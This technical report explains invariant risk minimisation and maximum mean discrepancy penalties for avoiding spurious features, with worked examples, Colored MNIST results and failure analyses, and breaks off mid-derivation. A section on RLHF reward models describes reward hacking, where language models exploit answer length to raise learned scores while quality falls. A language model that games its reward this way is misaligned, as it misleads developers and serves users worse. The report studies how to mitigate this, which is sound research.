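# Invariant risk minimisation and maximum mean discrepancy penalties against spurious features, and the problem of naming those features in advance

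## What is a spurious feature, and why does ordinary training learn it?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalties are two methods of training a machine-learning model not to rely on spurious features. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data, but whose link to that answer can change or disappear once the model is in use. Image classifiers, text classifiers and the reward models used to train language models all learn such features. The best-known example in reward models is the length of an answer.

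*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, gives the standard illustration. Someone trains a neural network on labelled photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on pictures like these but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The background is the spurious feature. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in all the environments of interest. An environment is a part of the data gathered or built under one set of conditions, and the strength of a spurious feature can differ from one environment to another. For example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country might show green pasture, and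 90% of those from another.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, considers sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The water in the background is spurious if the designer wants the model to classify by the bird itself, but it would be relevant if the designer wanted to sort birds by habitat, and the bird's appearance would then be the distraction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, also leave the analyst to decide what is spurious for the intended use. The strength of the correlation doesn't determine whether a feature is spurious, since a background could match the label in every training picture and still be spurious.

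### What ordinary training minimises

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how far a prediction $f(x_i)$ is from the label. ERM picks the model with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The sum pools all the data, and no term in it records where an example came from or whether a feature's link to the label is likely to last, so training favours any feature that lowers the average loss. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points out that ERM assumes the test data follow the same distribution as the training mixture. If they do, the model is right to use the background, because green really does make a cow more likely. That link may fail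 in pictures from somewhere else. A designer wants a model whose loss stays low even in the worst environment it may meet, but ERM minimises the average loss over the training environments.

The common practice of shuffling data also hides the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This discarded the information about which patterns hold across writers.

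### A data set small enough to solve by hand

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe a data set that shows the failure with nothing but arithmetic. The label Y is a fair coin, 0 or 1. Feature X1 agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Feature X2 agrees with it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2, and only 10% in the test. Given the label, the two features err independently, and the two training environments are the same size. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of examples of each kind:

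| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled training data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 both match Y | 60% | 67.5% | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only X1 matches Y | 15% | 7.5% | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Only X2 matches Y | 20% | 22.5% | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither matches Y | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When the two features agree, the best guess is their common value. When they disagree, the best guess is X2's value, because in the pooled data X2 alone is right in 21.25% of cases and X1 alone in 11.25%. The predictor with the fewest training errors therefore always follows X2. Its accuracy is 63.75 + 21.25 = 85% in training, but X2 matches the label only 10% of the time in the test, so its accuracy falls to 10%. A predictor that always followed X1 would be 75% accurate in both, but ERM doesn't choose it because its training accuracy is lower.

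More data would not help, because the percentages are already exact. Training on environment 1 alone would not help either, because even there, where X2 is at its weakest, it is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for X1. A model that outputs probabilities makes some use of X1, but this does not solve the problem. When the two features agree in the pooled data, they are right with probability 63.75/67.5, or 94%. In the test, both are wrong in 22.5% of cases, and in those cases the model gives the wrong label a probability of 94%.

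Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier built the same structure into an image data set called Colored MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour disagreed with the label in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained and tested on the same digits in grey scored about 73% in both.

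Both of these constructions flip labels so that the spurious feature is the better predictor. Real data are often less lopsided, but networks can still learn the spurious feature because they tend to learn simple features first. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) observes that ERM favours a strongly correlated spurious attribute when it is easier to learn, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) cites evidence that this happens even when the feature that matters is more informative but more complex. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a case of this for a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method. The true label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, meaning whether they differ, so neither input is informative on its own. A number of examples that is enough to learn this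 rule is no longer enough once the data also contain a spurious feature that correlates directly with the label.

### Answer length in reward models

In language models the length of an answer plays the part of the green pasture. Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a reward model: a model that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $R(x,y)$. Its training data are comparisons, each with an answer $y^+$ that an annotator preferred and an answer $y^-$ that the annotator did not. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

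$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + e^{R(x,y^-)}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)$$

The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. A tie gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while a one-point lead for the preferred answer gives 73% and a loss of 0.31. This is ERM again, with pairs of answers as the examples, so any feature that helps tell the preferred answer from the other will lower the loss.

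The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when this training raises the learned score but makes the answers worse by the standard the developers had in mind. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score goes with quality. Stronger optimisation moves the language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, and for those answers the score depends mainly on superficial correlates of quality, such as wordiness.

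Training can turn a slight preference in the data into a strong one in the language model. Suppose that annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time and that a reward model can use only length to predict their choices. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest when the longer answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher than the shorter one. In the formula used in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the best policy under the drift penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a language model that originally gave the long and short answers equally often would end up giving the long one 98% of the time.

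The bias toward longer answers in real preference data is about that size. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three data sets and found that people preferred the longer answer in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. Among answers to the same prompt, the scores from reward models trained on these data sets had correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. After RLHF, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces) on the first data set, a set of long-form questions called WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on the second and from 59 to 94 on the third. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the comparison held length constant. These were small models from 2023, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found rank correlations between length and score of 0.369 and 0.267 in two more recent reward models. The measure and the test data differ, so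 the figures do not show how much the problem has shrunk.

Length is less clearly spurious than the pasture, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some explicitly ask for long ones. The comparisons alone cannot settle whether length is spurious because, as Lamparth and colleagues stress, many different reward functions fit the same preferences equally well. A spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from one that matters.

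### Where spurious links come from

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three origins, and build each of them into text classification data to see how training responds.

The label may generate the feature. In the small data set, for example, X2 is a copy of the label with errors. Grunenwald and colleagues imitate this by inserting a word tied to the class before function words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test time. Something similar occurs in RLCD, the conversation data in which Singhal and colleagues found the 63.1% lean towards length. A model wrote the dispreferred answers under instructions such as to be unhelpful, so the label came first and the text, including its length, resulted from it.

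A spurious feature and the label may also share a common cause. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting, from a product review's text, how many readers will vote it helpful. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers also vote reviews helpful more often, then a cheerful tone will predict helpfulness although it contributes nothing to it. The link weakens when the mix of products changes. In the version by Grunenwald and colleagues, a hidden coin toss influences the label by a fixed rule, and a feature of the text copies the coin with 1% errors in the first environment, 10% in the second and 100% in the test.

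Selection differs in that it changes only which examples get into the data. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high rating within the collection and perhaps nowhere else. Selection can also produce the numbers in the small data set. If the label and the feature are independent fair coin flips, keeping every example in which they agree and a quarter of those in which they disagree makes the feature match the label 80% of the time. Keeping a ninth of the disagreements instead makes it match 90% of the time.

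Preference data need not fit any one of these. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality. In that case, length causes the recorded preference but not the quality that the preference was supposed to record.

### What a designer can add

The pooled data for X1, X2 and Y don't show that X2 is the feature that will fail. Lin and colleagues prove that the invariant features cannot in general be identified from inputs and labels alone, so the designer has to supply additional information.

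One option is to keep the environments separate by adding a column to the small data set that records whether each example came from environment 1 or 2. X1 then matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X2 matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, which identifies X2 as the spurious feature. IRM uses such differences to try to learn a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The designer doesn't need to know that X2 exists, but the rate at which X2 matches the label must differ between environments. If it had been 85% in both, the extra column would not have helped, and splitting a data set at random produces this situation.

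The alternative is for the designer to name a suspected spurious factor Z, such as the number of tokens in the answer, and record it for every example. An MMD penalty then pushes the model's outputs towards having the same distribution for every value of Z. Sometimes a proxy is enough. Veitch and colleagues, for example, use a review's star rating as a proxy for its sentiment. This method works within a single environment and does not need the strength of the link between Z and the label to vary, but the penalty covers only the factor that the designer measured.

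Both approaches require someone to decide before training which factors are spurious or which environments will expose them. Much of the work on reward hacking has the same requirement. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), existing remedies typically either require the spurious factors to be known beforehand or make a single repair without checking what later optimisation exploits.

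## How does invariant risk minimisation find stable features?

IRM grew out of a statistical method for finding causes. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes of an outcome Y, the distribution of Y given those variables stays the same when something disturbs the rest of the system, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this long-known fact in reverse. They searched for sets of variables whose relation to Y is the same in every environment, and inferred the causes from those sets.

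### Invariant causal prediction

Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that some set of variables $S^*$ predicts Y by the same linear rule in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients $\gamma^*$ are non-zero only for the variables in $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of those variables. The inputs $X^e$ may change between environments in any way, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed them.

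For every subset of the variables, the procedure fits a regression and tests whether the coefficients and the size of the errors are the same in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the variables that all the remaining subsets share. If each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a stable subset, then with probability at least 95% the procedure returns only variables in $S^*$. This is because $S^*$ is one of the subsets tested and passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the shared variables all lie within it.

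Although this guarantee covers false discoveries, the method can still miss causes, as the small data set from the previous section shows. There, X1 matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X2 matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. (All calculations from these rates below are original to this report.) With enough data, the test rejects every subset that includes X2. X1 alone passes, but so does the empty set, because the label is a fair coin in both environments and so has the same distribution in each. These two subsets have no variable in common, so the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues explain that, in general, disturbing an effect of Y only rules out that variable as a cause. They prove that the method finds every direct cause in a linear Gaussian model if, for example, there is a separate experiment on each variable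 other than Y. With a single environment, the method always returns the empty set.

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted something that would work for images and neural networks, where this search is impractical. Twenty variables already have about a million subsets, and the variables in an image are pixels, no subset of which amounts to the shape of a cow. The test on the errors also rejects some rules that a designer would want to keep. Their example is a chain in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

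$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best linear rule that uses only X1 gives it a weight of 1 in both. With X2 alone, the best weight is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both variables, X1 and X2 get weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment but 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The rule that uses X1 alone is therefore the only stable rule with any predictive power. Invariant causal prediction would still reject it because its errors are larger when $\sigma^2$ is 20. IRM requires only that the best prediction rule be the same in every environment, so it allows the errors to differ.

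### The two-level objective

IRM splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is then:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

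The constraint requires $w$ to be the best possible classifier for the features $\Phi(X)$ in each environment separately. Two people using these features, each with data from only one of the environments, could then settle on the same classifier.

With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the features, so the constraint requires each value of the features to have the same expected label in every environment where it occurs. *Against All Likelihood*, by IRM co-author Lopez-Paz (2026), restates this for cross-entropy as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the environment. This means that once an example's features are known, knowing its environment doesn't help predict its label.

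On the small data set it is possible to check each representation by hand. The table gives the probability that the best classifier assigns to its preferred label in each environment:

| What the representation keeps | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| X1 | 75% | 75% |
| X2 | 80% | 90% |
| Both, in cases where they agree | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Both, in cases where they disagree | 57.1% | 75% |

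Only the representations that keep nothing or keep X1 satisfy the constraint. IRM selects X1 because a predictor that uses it has a loss of 0.56 per environment, compared with 0.69 for one that always outputs 50%. Invariant causal prediction selected no features on the same data because it keeps only the features that all the stable subsets share, whereas IRM looks for the stable representation that predicts best.

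The objective is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking a candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment, and any change to $\Phi$ changes all of those classifiers. Training a neural network involves many thousands of such changes. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, describe the problem as "quite challenging", and Lopez-Paz calls it non-convex and computationally hard.

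A better algorithm may not be enough to find stable features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed problems with a single invariant direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of samples. They proved that no fast algorithm can find that direction if a related search problem is hard. They present this as a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how hard the search is on any particular data set.

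### From the objective to IRMv1

IRMv1 is an approximation that ordinary gradient-based training can optimise. Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraints with a penalty for each environment, which they multiply by a weight $\lambda$ and add to the loss. The penalty is zero when $w$ is the best classifier in that environment and positive otherwise. Training can then trade some accuracy for invariance.

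For a linear classifier and squared error, the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier in an environment is easy to compute, because the best classifier has a formula, but it works badly as a penalty. In the chain example, let $\Phi$ output X1 and $c \cdot$ X2, so that setting $c$ to zero removes the spurious feature. When $\sigma^2$ is 10, the best weight on the rescaled feature is $0.91/c$, since a larger weight undoes the shrinking. That weight is 9.1 at $c = 0.1$ and 91 at $c = 0.01$. The penalty is therefore very large when $c$ is close to its correct value of zero, and falls as the representation makes more use of X2.

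To avoid this, they use the equations that define the least-squares solution instead of the solution itself. The best classifier in environment $e$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\,w = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big]$$

and the penalty is the squared difference between the two sides. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. It also changes smoothly with $c$, and in the chain example it reaches its minimum at $c = 0$.

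This penalty can still be reduced without making the predictor more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling the weights leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this drives it towards zero. Any invertible change to the classifier can be made in the representation instead, so fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$ does not restrict the available predictors.

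What remains is to decide which $w$ to fix, and the answer is the number 1. For linear predictors with convex, differentiable losses, the paper proves that a predictor with weights $v$ is invariant if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. This condition involves only the finished predictor, so $\Phi$ can output a single number, and multiplying it by 1 leaves it as it is. $\Phi$ is now the whole predictor. The difference between the two sides of the least-squares equation is also, up to a constant factor, the derivative of the squared error with respect to $w$. Putting the derivative of any other loss in its place gives IRMv1:

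$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

In practice, the derivative is estimated from small batches of data. Squaring a noisy estimate gives a positive number on average even when the true derivative is zero. The published code therefore takes two separate batches from the same environment and multiplies their derivatives, which removes this bias.

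### What the gradient measures

Although $w$ stays fixed at 1, the derivative with respect to $w$ shows how multiplying all the model's outputs by slightly more than 1 would change the loss in one environment. If $\Phi$ is held fixed and the loss is convex, the slope at $w = 1$ is zero exactly when no rescaling of the outputs would lower the loss in that environment. Both *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) explain this equivalence. In a classifier, a positive slope means that the model is too confident for that environment, and a negative slope means that it isn't confident enough.

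For a yes-or-no label the model outputs a logit $o$, which the sigmoid function $\mathrm{sigmoid}(o) = 1/(1+e^{-o})$ turns into a probability. As *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows, the slope is then the average of $o\,(\mathrm{sigmoid}(o) - y)$ over the environment. Take a predictor that looks at one feature of the small data set and outputs $+c$ when the feature is 1 and $-c$ when it is 0. It assigns a probability of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(c)$ to the feature's value, which is the right label with probability $p$. The average works out as

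$$\text{gradient} = c\,\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(c) - p\big)$$

so the gradient compares the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy. The best $c$ on the pooled data is 1.10 for X1, which corresponds to a confidence of 75%, and 1.73 for X2, which corresponds to 85%. By the same original arithmetic as before:

| Predictor | Loss, env. 1 | Loss, env. 2 | Gradient, env. 1 | Gradient, env. 2 | Sum of squared gradients |
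|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, $c = 1.10$ | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2, $c = 1.73$ | 0.509 | 0.336 | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.0150 |

The X2 predictor is too confident in environment 1, where it is right only 80% of the time, and not confident enough in environment 2, where it is right 90% of the time. Adjusting $c$ can't fix both, because no single confidence can match both 80% and 90%.

The penalty is small, however. The losses add up to 1.125 for X1 and 0.845 for X2, a gap of 0.279, while the penalty term for X2 is only 0.0150 times $\lambda$, so X1 has the lower total only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Training can also produce predictors that mix the two features, so 19 isn't a threshold for IRMv1 as a whole, but the comparison shows why the weight has to be large. The sample code by Arjovsky and colleagues, which solves a version of the chain example, weights the penalty 100,000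 times as heavily as the error.

A weight this large can favour a useless model, because a model that always outputs zero also has no penalty. Tang and Liu (2024) note in *CRIC* that a representation that maps every input to zero likewise gets a perfect score on their own measure of invariance. In IRMv1, only the ordinary loss counts against this solution. Training may also fail to find the best solution. For linear predictors with squared error, the condition in each environment describes an ellipsoid, and the invariant predictors lie where all the ellipsoids meet. This intersection can have several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result can depend on where training starts.

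### The Colored MNIST experiment

The authors tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, the red and green digits that the previous section described. It is the small data set again, with the shape of the digit in place of X1, its colour in place of X2 and the same rates of agreement with the label. The authors trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The table gives the mean accuracy and, where there were runs to compare, the standard deviation:

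| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was 49.8 points higher. It still scored about 6 points below the network trained without colour on the test, and its accuracy fell by 4 points between training and test, which suggests that it still made some use of colour. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also plots how often the label was positive at each value of the logit for each network. The curves for the different environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM but diverged at extreme logits, which the paper attributes to the small number of examples there.

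This test was favourable to IRM because the link between shape and label was exactly the same in every environment, and the authors had set the strength of the colour link themselves. They acknowledge that a method that matches the distribution of outputs within each label could in principle have done equally well, because the mix of digits didn't change either. Their other experiment extended the chain example to ten-dimensional features, with hidden common causes and scrambled inputs in some versions. IRM recovered the true weights best in every version, and in most its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, including true causes, much as it does on the small data set.

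### When stability in training carries over

A rule that is stable in two training environments could still break in a third. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem about when this can't happen. Its setting is:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e\cdot\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The invariant variables $Z_1$ determine the outcome up to zero-mean noise independent of $Z_1$. The spurious variables $Z_2$ may correlate in any way with $Z_1$ and with the noise. The designer observes only $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ from which some linear map could recover $Z_1$. Unlike the corresponding result for invariant causal prediction, the theorem doesn't require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of experiment.

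Invariant risk minimisation needs more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of $X$ and $r$ is the number of independent directions the representation keeps. With 100 dimensions, a representation that keeps 50 directions needs more than 52 environments, and one that keeps a single direction needs more than 199.

The environments must also differ in the right way, a condition that goes by the name of linear general position. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

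$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e\varepsilon^e\big]$$

one from each environment, must together span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Roughly speaking, the environments have to supply enough constraints that don't follow from one another, which copies of the same environment cannot do. If both conditions hold, a representation of rank $r$ that gives an invariant predictor across the training environments gives one across all environments.

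The paper also proves that generic environments satisfy the diversity condition, since the covariances that violate it form a set of measure zero. But two random halves of one data set could also meet the condition, because their measured covariances differ slightly by chance, even though the split contains no information about which features are stable.

In practice, finding the invariant features depends on how much the environments differ. Zhou and colleagues measure this with a separation $\gamma$ (unrelated to the coefficients above), which is how far the average of a spurious feature moves between environments when the invariant features stay the same. If the separation is zero, it can be impossible to identify the invariant features even with unlimited data. If it is above zero, in a linear Gaussian setting, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to $1/(|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$,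 where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves this requirement, while doubling the separation cuts it to a quarter, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. This holds only if the environments shift every spurious direction, and a large shift in one feature does not help to expose another.

There was no such theorem for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a nonlinear version of general position but couldn't prove that it would usually hold. They also consider their linear theorem pessimistic, because the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the representation, whereas two were enough on Colored MNIST. That experiment suggests that IRM can work with few environments, but neither it nor the theorem shows how to predict whether two will be enough for a given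 network and data set.

### What the designer has specified

IRM requires the data to be partitioned into environments, but nobody has to label colour or length as spurious, or even record it as a variable. *ProME* (2026) notes that standard invariant-learning methods assume such a partition is given. Choosing the partition is itself a form of pre-specification, because it determines which features the method treats as spurious.

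Dividing the same small data set differently can reverse which feature IRM keeps. If we pool its two environments and split the examples by whether X1 matches the label, X1 is right 100% of the time in one part and never in the other, while X2 is right 85% of the time in both. IRM would then discard X1 and keep X2. No one would choose this partition on purpose, but dividing data by annotator could produce a milder version of it. If X1 matches the labels of careful annotators 90% of the time and those of careless ones 60% of the time, and X2 influences both groups equally, X1 would again look like the spurious feature.

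Peters and colleagues give a rule that excludes the first of these partitions, which is to divide the data only by something the label does not affect, such as a variable whose value was set earlier. Partitioning by annotator would satisfy this rule, since the annotator comes before the label. It fails because annotators directly affect the label, and the method assumes that environments do not change how the label is determined. Checking this assumption requires knowing how the data were produced. Lopez-Paz quotes a study of invariance in the social sciences according to which there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments, and considers this a central obstacle for machine learning too.

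A sound partition can still fail to expose a spurious feature, as it would if X2 matched the label equally often in both environments. The constraint would then exclude nothing, and IRM would give the same model as ERM. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls such features "spurious invariant features" and adds a separate step to filter them out of the features IRM keeps. Ahuja and colleagues note that a finite set of environments may allow invariant predictors other than the causal one.

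Answer length could easily be such a feature. If a developer divides preference data by the topic of the question, but annotators favour longer answers by the same margin on every topic, IRM will treat length as a mark of quality. Exposing length requires a partition in which that margin differs, and a developer would have to suspect length already to build one deliberately. When Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text, they knew which spurious features they had inserted, and deliberately gave them different strengths in different environments because the method depends on that variation. Partitioning by date, source or country requires less foresight and may expose features that nobody had thought of, provided that their strength differs across the partition.

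## When does invariant risk minimisation fail?

IRM can also fail when there are too few environments, even if they differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a certain number of environments is enough for linear models, but left open what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) answered this for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, and found that IRM with too few environments often does no better than ERM.

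### Too few environments

In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The invariant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ are Gaussian once the label is known:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change between environments. The learner receives a mixture of the two kinds of feature, from which both can be recovered. It has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

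If the mixture is linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of environments $E$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions $d_e$. When it does, every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. When $E \leq d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. IRM's optimal solution therefore relies on spurious features, and a better optimiser would not change this.

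IRM can fail when several unstable features combine into a stable one. In an illustrative example, one invariant feature has mean 1 when the label is +1, and two spurious features have means 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. The means change sign with the label, and all the variances are 1. Each spurious feature changes in strength, but their sum has mean 3 in both environments. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM does not penalise using it. The best linear classifier gives the invariant feature a weight of 2 and the sum a weight of 3, and linear ERM learns the same weights. This classifier is right 99% of the time in training, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone, but its accuracy drops to 7% if both spurious features reverse in the test. A third environment in which both spurious means are 2 would show that the sum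 is unstable, because its mean there would be 4.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor can satisfy the constraint using only spurious features and outperform the best invariant predictor in training. In the example, a predictor that uses only the sum is right 98% of the time.

By this count, two environments are enough for only one spurious dimension. Colored MNIST has just one, the colour, which may partly explain why IRM did well there. Photographs and text probably have many more.

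The number of environments needed depends on the Gaussian model, however. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study inputs that take only finitely many values. If the probabilities are an analytic (very smooth) function of an underlying parameter, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that full IRM would accept across the whole family of environments. Their version for continuous inputs needs infinitely many environments.

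### A predictor that changes outside the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. They draw a ball around the spurious mean of each training environment, for each label, large enough to contain nearly all of the data. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses all the features, as ERM would. Hardly any training examples lie outside, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero, and the loss can be slightly lower than that of the truly invariant predictor. The share of training data outside the balls is at most

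$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 200 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about 1.4 examples in 100 billion, so no realistic training set would contain one.

If the test data's spurious means are far enough from all the training means, nearly all the test data lie outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious links have also reversed strongly enough, its error rate is at least 97.5%, minus a small correction. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is no real improvement on ERM in this setting, because it is reliable only when the test data resemble the training data, where ERM already works.

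That conclusion goes further than the construction supports. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but not that gradient-based training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where each one lies. In Colored MNIST, both training environments contain every combination of shape and colour, so the predictor has no unseen region in which to change its behaviour. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* also includes a synthetic regression problem on which IRM had a lower error than ERM at every sample size. With 50 examples, the errors were 1.13 for IRM and 1.81 for ERM, and with 2,000 they were 0.58 and 0.74.

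### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure in a problem with only two features and unlimited data. The problem has the same structure as the small data set from the earlier sections, with the features and the label coded as −1 and +1. At the original rates, IRMv1's constraint leads to the right predictor. They then changed the rates so that X1 matches the label 90% of the time in both environments, while X2 matches it 80% of the time in the first and 75% in the second. X1 is now the better predictor in both, which should make the problem easier.

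Consider a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ with squared error. Let $a = 0.8$ be the correlation of X1 with the label, and let $b_e$ be that of X2, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. IRMv1's derivative is zero in an environment when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which gives either the zero predictor or the invariant predictor with $w_1 = 0.8$. The other is $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, and substituting this back gives

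$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}} = \pm 0.33$$

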